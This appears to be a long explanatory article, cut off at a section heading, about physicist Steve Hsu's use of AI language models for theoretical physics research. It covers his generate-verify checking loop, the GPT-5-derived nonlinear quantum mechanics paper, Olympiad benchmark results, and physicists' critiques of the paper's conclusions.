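# Steve Hsu on AI as a tool for scientific and mathematical research

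## How Hsu rates AI as a research colleague

Steve Hsu is a physicist at Michigan State University, where he holds professorships in theoretical physics and in computational mathematics, science and engineering. He works on quantum field theory, black holes, cosmology, the foundations of quantum mechanics and computational genomics, according to the biography for his talk *AI and Frontier Science Research*. He studied at Caltech and Berkeley, held posts at Yale and the University of Oregon, served as Michigan State's senior vice-president for research, and has founded several companies. He writes a blog, *Information Processing*, and hosts a podcast, *Manifold*. Since late 2025 he has described at length, mostly on the podcast, his experience of doing physics with AI models. His main example is a published physics paper whose central idea, he says, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.

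GPT-5 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text. It learns from trillions of words, including textbooks and most of the research literature in physics and mathematics. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time; in late 2025 they included GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. After a model has learned to predict text (pre-training), developers train it on particular kinds of task (post-training). Neither stage guarantees that the output is true, and models sometimes produce fluent, plausible falsehoods, which Hsu calls confabulation and most people call hallucination.

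Mathematicians can get around this with formal verification. A person or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every line against fixed rules. If the proof has a gap, the check fails, however persuasive the argument sounded in English. Readers therefore don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people cared about. Hsu once mistakenly called Lean AI software in print. The checker contains no language model, which is why its result is worth having. Most reasoning in theoretical physics isn't written in this form, so physicists rely on slower checks, such as redoing the algebra, asking a colleague or waiting for a referee.

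### His ratings, 2023 to 2026

Well before he published with a language model, Hsu (2023) gave a talk on them to theoretical physicists at Oxford, which he released that May as the podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*. He was already worried about errors then, since after the basics of neural networks and what the models can do, the chapter list shows about twelve minutes on hallucination.

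In December 2025, Hsu said that working with a frontier model is like having a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague" down the hall, a phrase people now associate with him. You walk in with an idea and ask whether anyone has tried it. The colleague, who knows the entire literature, leaps to the blackboard and writes out a hundred lines. Some of them may be deep, and others may be wrong, either through a simple slip or because the whole approach is mistaken. Hsu added that the comparison fails in one respect, because a human genius's belief that field A resembles field B is already some evidence that it does, while the same suggestion from a model deserves less confidence.

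Calculation errors were becoming rare by then, and the mistakes that wasted researchers' time were conceptual. Typically, a model recommends a technique from a distant field B for a problem in field A. The model was trained on the literature of both fields, but the researcher usually knows only A, so the suggestion sounds exciting and the researcher cannot judge it without learning B. Hsu thought about this in terms of return on investment, and argued that a tool that usually helps but occasionally wastes ten hours is much less useful than it first appears. The models could also solve homework problems from undergraduate and graduate physics courses in seconds or minutes, and he found that they sometimes understood his old papers better than his colleagues did. However, they still lacked the understanding of someone who had spent twenty years in one specialty.

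In his year-end episode, a couple of weeks later, Hsu said that the models had not been particularly good at high-level mathematics a year before, but that very few people could now compete with them on contest problems. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, he said an off-the-shelf model typically solved about one of the six problems. The same models solved five, a gold-medal score, when a program made them write a proof, look for faults in it and revise. He suspected that many people who dismissed AI had only ever seen a model's first answer to a single prompt. Even so, he did not think a model could replace a highly experienced research scientist.

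In a February 2026 *Spectator* essay, *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu (2026) gave a practical reason for not treating the models as autonomous researchers, which is that their errors can have serious consequences. He cared less about whether a model reasons like a person than about whether a researcher can arrange the work to catch errors early and with little effort. In his own arrangement, one instance of a model proposes a step and others check it for errors. He wanted models to produce intermediate products that somebody could check, such as a derivation, a counterexample, or a translation of a theorem into a formal language.

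Hsu is noticeably less enthusiastic about AI in the essay than in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the paper in which he first set out his method. In the paper, he described the models as active participants in research and expected them to look more and more like autonomous agents, though he granted that they do not understand physics as people do. The two positions are compatible, since the paper is mostly about where AI is heading and the essay is about how to use it day to day, but each on its own gives a rather different impression of his views.

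By the summer of 2026, Hsu no longer had much doubt that the models were useful. In the episode *State of AI, Summer 2026*, Hsu (2026) reported that most of the researchers he knew were using them daily to check calculations and review the literature, and occasionally to get a new idea. He rated the models "maybe not quite at the level of the very, very best human researchers", mainly because it was still unclear whether they could produce a fundamentally new idea. He also repeated his warning about wild goose chases almost word for word.

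He also made a new comparison, saying that scientists who knew the models expected them to become as useful to a senior professor as a very good graduate student or postdoc. I think this describes a different kind of usefulness from the December genius analogy, not a lower rating. The December analogy was about flashes of insight from a source nobody can rely on, while the summer one was about long, tiring work that a professor can hand over.

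That view dates from the summer of 2026, and the models have improved since. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the journalist Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a test of fifty unpublished research problems, each of which would take a top physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, with one human prompt per problem. "Unreliable" is no longer a fair description of the models, at least on well-defined calculations. The December warning is harder to dismiss for open-ended research, where there are no known answers to check against.

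### Why the models got better

Hsu's explanation for the models' improvement has shifted somewhat. At the end of 2025 he gave much of the credit to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a good score. His example was symbolic mathematics, such as the integrals, algebra and other routine manipulations that physicists do every day. Programs such as Mathematica already do these by known procedures and almost never get them wrong. A laboratory can therefore use such a program to generate a nearly unlimited supply of problems with trustworthy answers, and train the model on them. Each step in a problem may be easy, but the model learns to carry out five in a row without a mistake. In his experience, the models went from pretty unreliable at this to pretty reliable over about a year, though he would not have called them 99% reliable. A physicist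 can also write to them much as one would write to a graduate student, without having to use Mathematica's rigid syntax.

By the summer he put more weight on the role of human experts in training. Hsu described a cottage industry in which professors, postdocs and other scientists earn money by writing out how they solve problems, including their thoughts as they work, and the laboratories train models on the results. Some of the data is synthetic, but he thought most of it depended heavily on human experts. He called the process brute force. Ideally the models would improve by reasoning and checking among themselves, but he thought this was not yet happening. He said he believed this account but did not know it for sure. His caution seems right, since the leading American laboratories do not publish their training methods.

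### Experts and students

If only a specialist can spot the serious errors, the benefit of the models should depend on who is using them, and Hsu thinks it does. He expects a very large boost in productivity for the thousands of physicists and mathematicians who have published many papers and know their own specialty thoroughly, if they use the models judiciously. Some of the gain comes from calculation and the occasional idea, but a good deal comes from duller work such as searching the literature, proofreading, typesetting and adding citations.

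He is much more worried about doctoral students. To an outsider, somebody in the third or fourth year of a PhD already looks like an expert. To Hsu such a person is still something of a novice, and could easily use the models to turn out large amounts of subtly wrong work. The danger is in "subtly". A student can catch nonsense, but a plausible argument with one bad assumption borrowed from another field will get past anyone who does not know that field. His advice to students is to be extra careful and to start practising anyway. (Some critics replied that Hsu, with well over thirty years of publishing behind him, had been taken in himself. He disagrees.)

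This is an experienced user's judgement, and Hsu cites no study comparing experts and students on the same task. It is consistent with his account of how the errors arise, but it points to a problem with an idea he reported in the summer. He said some departments had discussed admitting fewer PhD students, though none that he knew of had done it. Training a new graduate to be useful takes a professor years, and many professors would rather spend the time working with a model. But if only experts can use the models safely, someone has to keep training experts. Hsu concedes that this is a problem in the long run, but suggests that science may need fewer experts because each will get more done. That could be true, but it depends on the further assumption that the models will need less and less supervision.

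### The "stochastic parrot" objection

Hsu thinks some critics are too pessimistic when they call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine scraps of their training text according to probability. He is more open to a milder view, that the models generate text resembling human reasoning but do not themselves reason, either as people do or as a program like Lean does by applying hard rules.

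Hsu grants the milder version for the sake of argument. Even if GPT-5 produced a connection between two bodies of physics only because it looked like things in the training data, the connection may still be correct, and a physicist can find out by working through it. The Olympiad proofs are correct whatever went on inside the models that wrote them. Hsu made the same point in the *Spectator*, where he argued that something real has happened if a new proof stands up to human scrutiny or, better, to formal verification.

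That seems right for mathematics, where Lean checks proofs independently of the model, but the argument is only as strong as the check. In physics, Hsu applies the argument more cautiously, to results that survive peer review, and referees miss things. The argument is weaker still when the checker is another language model, as it often is in Hsu's own method. If the first model only imitates reasoning, so does the second, and two models trained on the same papers may well miss the same errors. Hsu replies that different families of model fail in different ways, so checking one against another removes some of the errors, and he does not want models to be the final judge of anything. Even when a bad suggestion can be checked, refuting it can waste ten hours.

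### His ties to the industry

Hsu is open about working with companies that build these systems. He has collaborated with Google DeepMind on Co-Scientist, an enhanced version of Gemini that its developers intend as a collaborator for research scientists. He credits two of its creators, Juraj Gottweis and Vivek Natarajan, with helping him understand how to use models and what can go wrong. Elon Musk's company xAI invited him for a week, during which he built a prototype browser tool that partly automates his method of checking one model's work with another. The tool ran on xAI's Grok but can use other models. Hsu also speaks more generally of working with leading American laboratories to improve their models' performance in frontier research.

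Hsu also has commercial interests in AI. He founded SuperFocus, which sells AI agents and applications, and the 2023 Oxford lecture included a segment on the company's testing. The summer 2026 episode opens with a recruitment message for Mechanize, a startup where he has friends. Mechanize supplies the top laboratories with practice environments for training and testing their models. One of the advertised jobs paid $300,000 a year to invent puzzles that language models cannot yet solve.

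All this gives Hsu a better view of the models than most physicists have and some reason to think well of them, but he does not simply promote them. He says that Co-Scientist, too, led him on wild goose chases. He credits an OpenAI model with the idea for his paper, but he does not name OpenAI among the companies he collaborates with, and in the summer episode he warned investors that it might be worth closer to $300 billion than the trillion dollars then expected at its stock-market launch. His claim about training data probably calls for the most caution. He says that models improve mainly because experts prepare material for them. Mechanize is in a closely related business, and the project that excited him most in December 2025 was getting more scientists to generate such data by using the models in their research.

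## How the GPT-5 physics paper was made

Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), whose main idea he credits to GPT-5, began as a reading test. For about six months he had been trying out the major models on physics and mathematics, often by giving a model one of his own papers and asking questions about it. He knew the answers, so he could quickly tell whether the model had understood. He would ask for the paper's conclusions, then for later work that built on it. The answers about later work were mostly right but occasionally included a paper that didn't exist.

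This time he used a 2014 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he wrote with C. M. Ho. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time, is linear, which means the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Nobody has shown that nature is exactly linear. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg worked out how to add small nonlinear terms, which make the law of change depend on the state itself, and how to test for them. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski then found that such terms would allow faster-than-light signals. Ho and Hsu moved the problem from a few particles to quantum fields, which fill all of space, and found that nonlinear terms would instantly entangle two distant wave packets that had never interacted. Hsu remembers several rounds of review with referees who clearly didn't follow the argument, but he says GPT-5 summarised it correctly straight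 away.

### The prompt and the equation

Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare studies of nonlinearity in ordinary quantum mechanics with treatments that take quantum field theory into account. His prompt also told the model that field theory implies the nonlinearity "must involve the entire wave functional". A wave functional is the quantum state of a whole field, with an amplitude for every configuration the field could take across space. He says he would word the prompt a little differently now, but reproduced it as he typed it.

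GPT-5 ended its summary by offering, unprompted, to sketch the problem in the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation, a way of writing quantum field theory that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s. In this formulation, the state belongs to a slice through spacetime, not to a moment on a single clock, and the equation gives the change in the state when the slice moves forward slightly at one point. The choice of slices is only a choice of coordinates, so it should not affect any prediction. Physicists call this requirement foliation independence. GPT-5 predicted that a nonlinear theory of this kind would fail the requirement unless it reduced to a linear one.

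Hsu thought this might be a hallucination, but he was intrigued and told the model to go ahead. Within seconds it produced a long derivation containing the equation that became the core of the paper. The equation is a condition that a nonlinear theory must meet for its predictions to be independent of the slicing.

How much credit GPT-5 deserves depends partly on the prompt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, calls the prompt's phrase about the wave functional "a pretty big pointer", since the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation is a natural one for wave functionals. But he was impressed by the next step, in which GPT-5 started from foliation independence and derived what it requires of a nonlinear theory. He could not see that as a rehash of an earlier strategy. Hsu also writes in the *Spectator* that he "pushed" GPT-5 towards relativistic field theory before it made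 the suggestion. So a human chose the topic and the direction, and the model supplied the formalism and the equation. Hsu describes the origin of the main idea as "de novo", which seems fair for the equation but rather too strong for the whole project. He regards the work as ordinary research, in which somebody combines two ideas and sees where they lead, and doesn't compare it to that of Einstein or Planck.

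He then checked the result. The article includes a second derivation, which gives the same equation. It compares the effects of deforming the slice at two points, first in one order and then in the opposite order. The models also did most of the algebra for the examples, including one based on Weinberg's original proposal. Some models made small errors, which other models caught, and Hsu worked through the calculation himself.

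### Generate–verify in practice

Hsu did most of this by hand, in a loop. He pastes the answer from one model instance, the generator, into a separate instance, the verifier, with a very short prompt: "You are a world class theoretical physicist. Check the following for errors." He also asks the verifier to review every equation and reasoning step, list any problems, and give a summary. A model then revises the work based on the criticism, and Hsu passes the new version to another verifier, often one from a different company. If several verifiers agree that the work is sound, he says that the loop has converged.

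GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max did most of the work on the paper. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the last rounds of checking. He also recommends more demanding checks, such as asking the verifier to cite technical papers. He ran the finished work through Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, and its output agreed with the results.

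The verifier is a separate instance because models, like people, are bad at finding errors in what they have just written. The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, finds that self-checking reduces errors only mildly. A fresh instance checks the argument without the reasoning that produced it. Using several verifiers should help too. If each independently missed one error in five, five verifiers would all miss the same error only about once in 3,000 times. Real models do not fail independently, so Hsu mixes model families to bring them closer to independence.

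In Hsu's experience, a failure to converge is a strong sign that something is wrong, while convergence is a somewhat weaker sign that the result is right.

### The detour into axiomatic field theory

The first half of that rule comes from the most serious mistake of the project. While Hsu was following up the equation, a model suggested using results from axiomatic quantum field theory, a branch of mathematical physics that proves theorems from explicit assumptions. It named the Reeh–Schlieder theorem, by which operations in one small region can approximate any state of the whole field, and the split property, by which regions with a gap between them can count as independent systems. Both concern what events in one place imply about another, so the suggestion looked promising for a paper about locality.

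Hsu didn't work in that field and had to learn a good deal of it. He eventually realized that the theorems follow from axioms that describe ordinary, linear quantum theory, and that a nonlinear modification probably breaks some of those axioms. The theorems can't establish properties of a theory in which their assumptions fail. Every step of such an argument could look correct to a reader who didn't check whether the axioms still applied.

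The verifiers' verdicts conflicted throughout. One would rate the approach fruitful, the next would rate it wrong, and further rounds didn't resolve the disagreement. Hsu now suggests that a researcher who doesn't want to learn the other field can run the idea past a varied set of models and be suspicious if their verdicts never converge. That is sensible as a quick first filter, but it rests on his recollection of one project, and he gives no count of how often the verdicts on good ideas also failed to converge or how often bad ideas passed.

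### Precedents and the referee

Well into the research, Hsu began to worry that GPT-5 had simply read the equation somewhere. He asked many models whether the Tomonaga–Schwinger conditions for state-dependent quantum mechanics were already in the literature, told them to search carefully, and kept pressing them. They found no earlier version, and by December 2025 no physicist had shown him one either.

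This was a good but narrow test of whether the equation was new. A search for the same equation can miss an older answer to the same question that uses different mathematics. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London objected to this kind of oversight in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on the blog *superposer*. Such a search can also miss problems with the formalism itself. Kajuri pointed to a 1994 paper on such problems with more than a hundred citations, and Hsu thanked him for the reference.

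After Hsu submitted the article, a referee asked him to try the equation on a nonlinear theory that the physicists David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed specifically to respect causality. Hsu had not studied the theory in detail. He gave it to the AI models and asked them to calculate the conditions and explain their physical meaning.

The calculation depends on whether the past light cones of two separate points overlap. A point's past light cone contains every event that could have influenced it without travelling faster than light, and in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, the law at each point depends on what happened in that cone. The cones generally do overlap, since two places too far apart to affect each other now can still have been influenced by the same earlier events. Hsu expected language models to be bad at this, and by his account Gemini and Qwen-Max got it wrong. GPT-5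 got it right in seconds, in a compact notation that he liked. After several rounds of verification the other two agreed with its answer, and Hsu checked it himself. The theory failed the condition, which a human referee had thought of testing. Kajuri considers the failure potentially the paper's most important result.

The episode also shows a weakness in treating agreement between models as a sign of correctness. Two of the three models were wrong at first, so a simple vote could have rejected the right answer. Their later agreement is weaker evidence than three separate derivations would have been, because by then they were reviewing work that already contained the answer.

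Liu reports a clearer case from mathematics. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real, then found a mistake. In the same notes, Liu reports a comparison of methods on 94 solutions to research problems, using a deliberately weak model and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Within that limit, a single judge could not catch any of the invalid solutions, a vote among 16 samples caught 35.9% of them, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. Voting is therefore much better than asking once, but it still missed most of the invalid solutions.

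Another limit of Hsu's verifier prompt is that it covers equations and steps but not whether the equation measures what the author thinks it measures. Oppenheim (2025) later attacked the paper on this point in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Olympiad evidence

Hsu's paper is a single case, so he also cites other people's work. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, automated a stricter version of the loop for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model first writes a solution, under instructions to put rigour ahead of the final answer and to state any gaps, then reviews and improves it. A verifier writes a bug report that separates critical errors, which break the proof, from gaps in the justification. An optional check removes false alarms from the report. The model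 then revises its solution and the verifier checks it again. The process ends when the solution passes five checks out of five or keeps failing.

Hsu's figure of five out of six comes from this pipeline, which reached that score with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. None of them solved the sixth problem. In the first experiments, Gemini received hints for two problems (try induction, try analytic geometry), but it later solved both without hints, using more computation.

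For comparison, Huang and Yang quote scores of 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5 from MathArena, an independent evaluation project. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the most promising, which people then graded. Huang and Yang give their own result as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. They report no score for a single attempt, but they do say that the first drafts were generally poor.

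Hsu's statement that the underlying models typically solved "one out of six" therefore doesn't come directly from these figures. It is closer to the result in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved one problem and earned partial credit on two more. But Gemini had four tries, and each try was the best of 32. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that none of five public models, including Gemini, produced a completely correct solution in the same contest. One out of six is probably too high for a single answer to a single prompt, which if anything helps Hsu's argument.

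Some of the improvement came from extra computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens, or pieces of text, to think about each query. Its first draft nearly always used them all, so each later step gave it more tokens to work with. But the baseline also used a lot of computation, and an outside test supports the method. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code came out. The score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants instead of 92nd.

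Huang and Yang used the same model as solver and verifier, so their result supports repeated checking but doesn't test Hsu's preference for mixing model families, which they only suggest as a next step. The second round of First Proof, a 2026 test on ten research-level problems, provides some evidence for mixing. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system built around ChatGPT that could query a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. That system solved six or seven problems, against four or five for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone. The difference is small on a ten-problem test, and in some cases the systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges for a wrong answer.

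Success at the Olympiad does not necessarily carry over to research. Hsu calls contest problems narrow. The five that the models solved were also fairly easy by Olympiad standards, as Epoch AI pointed out, and most could be solved with the obvious approach, while the sixth required creativity. More importantly, contest problems are guaranteed to have solutions. Liu notes that research problems are not, that old techniques often don't transfer, and that one bad lemma can waste all the work built on it. In research it is also hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything, and the published record contains errors and omits most failed attempts. Hsu's detour fits this description, because he had to find out whether the rules still applied, whereas an Olympiad verifier can take the question and the rules as given.

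Some of the benefit carries over. Rethlas, a generate-verify system that Liu describes, used GPT-5.5 to prove an open result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, after GPT-5.5 Pro alone had produced a wrong proof. A single generate-verify loop pursues one hypothesis at a time, but some problems require several. This kind of loop failed all three times on a harder combinatorics problem, which a larger system of seven agents sharing verified intermediate results solved in about five days.

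### What Hsu disclosed

In the acknowledgements of the journal article, Hsu says he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". He says he checked every aspect of the paper and takes full responsibility for it. In the companion paper, which he released after the journal had accepted the article, Hsu writes that the main idea "originated de novo from GPT-5" and that he used the models extensively to perform calculations, find errors and generate the finished paper. In the abstract for a later talk, he refers to the "main ideas", in the plural.

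The two accounts could both be true. Checking and formatting may well have taken up most of Hsu's time with the models, and "primarily" leaves room for other uses. But Hsu says that at the decisive step the model had the idea and he checked it, and the acknowledgement doesn't mention this. Anyone who read only the journal article would assume that a physicist had the idea and used software to check and tidy it.

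The companion paper largely corrects this, since it reproduces the main prompts and part of GPT-5's derivation. Hsu tried to post it in the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, which rejected it, perhaps through an automatic filter. He says he did not set out to write an AI-generated paper and was simply being open about what had happened, and Kajuri calls him "commendably transparent". He deserves that praise for the companion paper, but less so for the article. If the referee knew only what the acknowledgement discloses, they could at least judge the equation without prejudice for or against AI. But they would also have had no special reason to ask what a model might have missed in the older literature, which is where critics looked within days of Hsu's announcement.

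## What physicists found when they checked the paper

The physicists who checked Hsu's paper mostly accept the equation GPT-5 proposed. They dispute what it tests and what the paper concludes from it, and one argues that the central claim is false.

### Linearity and slices of spacetime

Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, so the parts of a superposition, such as an atom in a combination of two places, evolve independently. With a nonlinear term, what happens to one part can depend on the other. Hsu says he would probably bet that nature is exactly linear, but that such an exact property is worth testing because everything else in physics has some nonlinearity.

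Some physicists have a more specific reason to care, because they suspect that gravity is not a quantum force and responds to the average distribution of matter in a quantum state. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (Fedida and Kent, 2026) explains that this leads to a nonlinear version of the Schrödinger equation at low speeds.

Relativity makes any such change harder because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Each observer's "now" is a different slice through spacetime, and slices can also be curved. Kajuri compares them to odd ways of cutting a lasagna. Any two separate points on one slice are spacelike separated, meaning that light can't get from one to the other in the time between them.

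Moving the slice forward slightly at a point x and then at a distant point y should give the same final state as moving it in the opposite order, because nothing at either point has had time to affect the other. In his paper, Hsu asks whether this still holds when the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum system changes over time, depends on the state.

### The equation and the condition

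The paper starts from the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation with a nonlinear term added:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle=\left(H_x+N_x[\Psi]\right)|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle$$

Here $|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle$ is the state of the field on the slice $\Sigma$, and $\delta/\delta\sigma(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes as the slice moves forward at x. The symbol $i$ is the square root of minus one, and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. On the right, $H_x$ is the ordinary Hamiltonian density at x, and $N_x[\Psi]$ is the new term, which may depend on the entire state. Without that term, this is the equation from the 1940s.

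If the order of the two moves is not to matter, the following condition must hold for every pair of spacelike-separated points:

$$[H_x,N_y]+[N_x,H_y]+[N_x,N_y]+i\hbar\left(\delta_y N_x-\delta_x N_y\right)=0$$

A bracket such as $[A,B]$ is a commutator, $AB-BA$, which is zero when two operators can act in either order with the same result. The first two brackets pair the ordinary Hamiltonian at one point with the nonlinear term at the other, and the third pairs the two nonlinear terms. The last terms arise from state-dependence. $\delta_y N_x$ is the change in the nonlinear term at x when moving the slice at y changes the state, and $\delta_x N_y$ is the reverse.

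Hsu describes this requirement, the integrability condition, as necessary but not sufficient. A theory that fails it depends on the slicing, but one that passes could still have other problems. The condition itself has held up well. Fedida and Kent use one with the same structure for their own theory and derive it directly from the product rule in calculus. The derivation is short, which suggests that GPT-5 contributed mostly by thinking to ask the question.

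### Three nonlinear theories

Hsu applies the condition to three kinds of nonlinear term. The first follows Weinberg's proposal:

$$N_x[\Psi]=\lambda\,\langle\hat O(x)\rangle\,\hat O(x)$$

$\hat O(x)$ is some measurable quantity at x, the angle brackets denote its average in the current state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Everything in the term refers to the single point x. When Hsu substitutes the term into the condition, each part reduces to commutators between operators at x and operators at y. In ordinary field theory these commutators are zero, a rule called microcausality. Weinberg's term therefore satisfies the condition as long as microcausality still holds.

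The second term replaces the average at x with a weighted average over all of space. Moving the slice at y then changes the average there, which immediately changes the nonlinear term at x. This term fails even if microcausality holds. The third, the Kaplan–Rajendran term, uses averages over the past light cone of x. It also fails, according to the calculation Hsu made for the referee.

Gisin and Polchinski had already shown that Weinberg's theory has a serious problem with relativity, so a test that the theory passes should have raised suspicion. The paper instead argues that microcausality breaks down. In a linear theory, the same unitary operator (one that preserves total probability) evolves every state, and operators that commute at the start continue to commute. In a nonlinear theory, the operator depends on the state, so Hsu sees no guarantee that they will. He also cites his 2014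 result with Ho, in which distant wave packets became entangled instantly.

That argument is too weak to support the abstract's claim that nonlinear modifications lead to violations of the condition. On his podcast, Hsu said only that microcausality becomes "questionable". Kajuri points out that the argument shows that microcausality need not hold, not that it fails. He sketches a calculation that leads him to suspect that microcausality survives whenever the nonlinear term is local.

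### Nonlinearity or nonlocality?

Oppenheim compared these results with some linear theories and noticed a pattern. A Hamiltonian is local if its contribution at each point involves only that point. A linear Hamiltonian that multiplies operators at two distant points is nonlocal, and it also fails the test.

| Theory | Nonlinear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local field theory | No | Yes | Yes |
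| Operators at distant points multiplied together | No | No | No |
| Weinberg's term | Yes | Yes | Yes, if microcausality holds |
| Average over all of space | Yes | No | No |
| Kaplan–Rajendran | Yes | No | No, by Hsu's calculation |

The results vary with the "Local?" column and are unrelated to the "Nonlinear?" column. Oppenheim concludes that the condition addresses a different question from the one in the paper.

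This is a strong objection, but Kajuri qualifies it. In the linear nonlocal theory, the commutators fail to cancel. In the averaged theories they do cancel, and the failure comes from the $\delta$ terms, which exist only when the Hamiltonian depends on the state. The condition can therefore detect nonlocality that is easy to overlook because it is inside a state-dependent term. Kajuri thinks this could still make the condition useful for ruling out some theories, even though it does not rule out Weinberg's.

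### The entangled pair

According to Oppenheim, the real obstacle to nonlinear quantum mechanics is entanglement combined with measurement. In his example, Alice and Bob are far apart and share two particles in a singlet state, so their spins are always opposite when measured along the same direction. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a Weinberg-type term, $\lambda\langle Z_B\rangle Z_B$, where $Z_B$ is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down.

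Before anyone measures, Bob's spin is equally likely to be up or down, so the average $\langle Z_B\rangle$ and the extra term are both zero. If Alice then measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's is down, the average becomes −1, and the extra term becomes $-\lambda Z_B$. Alice's measurement has changed Bob's Hamiltonian instantly, even though her operator commutes with $Z_B$. GPT-5's condition covers the smooth evolution of the state from slice to slice, but not Alice's measurement.

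Bob would not actually notice anything in this case, since the new term only changes the phase of a spin that already points down. To send a message, Alice has to choose between two measurements. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, solves the equations for a variant of Gisin's original example, in which a spin turns about the z axis at a rate proportional to its average x component. Applied to Alice and Bob's pairs, they give a signal:

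- If Alice measures along z, Bob's spin points up or down. Its x component is zero, so it doesn't turn.
- If she measures along x, Bob's spin points along plus or minus x. The two cases turn in opposite directions, and both end up closer to plus y.

After a time $t$, Bob's average spin along y is zero in the first case and $\tanh(\omega t)$ in the second, where $\omega$ sets how fast the spins turn. With enough pairs, he can tell which measurement Alice chose sooner than light could travel from her to him. In linear quantum mechanics, his averages would be the same either way.

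Gisin published his argument in 1990 and Polchinski's followed in 1991, so Oppenheim could say physicists had known the answer for 35 years. Diósi (2016), in *Nonlinear Schrödinger Equation in Foundations*, calls Gisin's result the best-known anomaly of nonlinear theories. Hsu's paper cites both men but treats their result as another sign that distant systems affect each other through the shared state. It does not analyze the role of measurement.

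In a comment on Oppenheim's *superposer* post, Hsu replied that he might agree that nonlinearity is very hard to fit into quantum mechanics, but that the question was still worth examining in field theory. He said that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that actual no-go theorems are notoriously hard to produce. He has a point about the theorems, since Fedida and Kent argue that Gisin's argument fails if a measurement changes the state only inside its future light cone, the region that light from the measurement can reach. But Oppenheim also objected to the paper's answer, which Hsu's reply does not defend.

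### Diósi's comment

In February 2026, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest made the most direct challenge to the paper's conclusion in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026). He accepts that the integrability condition is the right test of covariance, the requirement that a theory take the same form however one slices spacetime, but argues that Weinberg's local term passes this test without any proviso.

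Diósi's main argument is about the operator that evolves the state. This operator depends on the initial state, as Hsu says, but once the initial state is fixed, it is an ordinary unitary operator. It therefore preserves commutators, and microcausality still holds. Diósi also finds that, in the paper, both the state and the fields evolve under the same operator. This cancels the change, so averages that should vary stay at their initial values. He avoids the problem by using the interaction picture, a standard method in which the fields evolve as if there were no interaction and the state carries the rest of the evolution. The fields then commute at spacelike separation as usual, and the extra terms in the condition are zero.

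The instant entanglement in the 2014 paper doesn't help Hsu either, because Ho and Hsu used a nonlocal term. With a local term, each packet's evolution depends only on averages at its own location, so two packets that start unentangled stay that way. Gisin's argument, by contrast, starts with Alice and Bob sharing an entangled pair.

In his September paper, Diósi extends the argument to the more general question of whether the Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures remain equivalent in a nonlinear theory. In the Schrödinger picture, the state changes over time, while in the Heisenberg picture the operators change instead. Hsu had suggested that the Heisenberg picture breaks down. Diósi shows that the two still give the same predictions when the nonlinearity depends on current averages, and that local fields continue to commute. He writes that his disagreement with Hsu's paper prompted the work.

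Oppenheim and Diósi agree that Weinberg's term passes the condition, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Oppenheim thinks the test fails because it accepts a theory that violates relativity. Diósi considers the test sound and the theory covariant. In his view, the theory violates causality by allowing faster-than-light signals, but only when somebody adds measurements that collapse the state.

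Much of the disagreement is about whether measurement counts as part of the theory. Diósi's proof covers the evolution between measurements. If Alice's measurement changes Bob's Hamiltonian "at once", somebody has to specify the slice on which the change happens, and relativity doesn't supply one. A theory that includes this kind of collapse therefore depends on the slicing, which supports Oppenheim. But that conclusion comes from collapse and entanglement, while Hsu's paper bases its conclusion on a breakdown of microcausality that neither critic accepts.

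### Does the Kaplan–Rajendran result survive?

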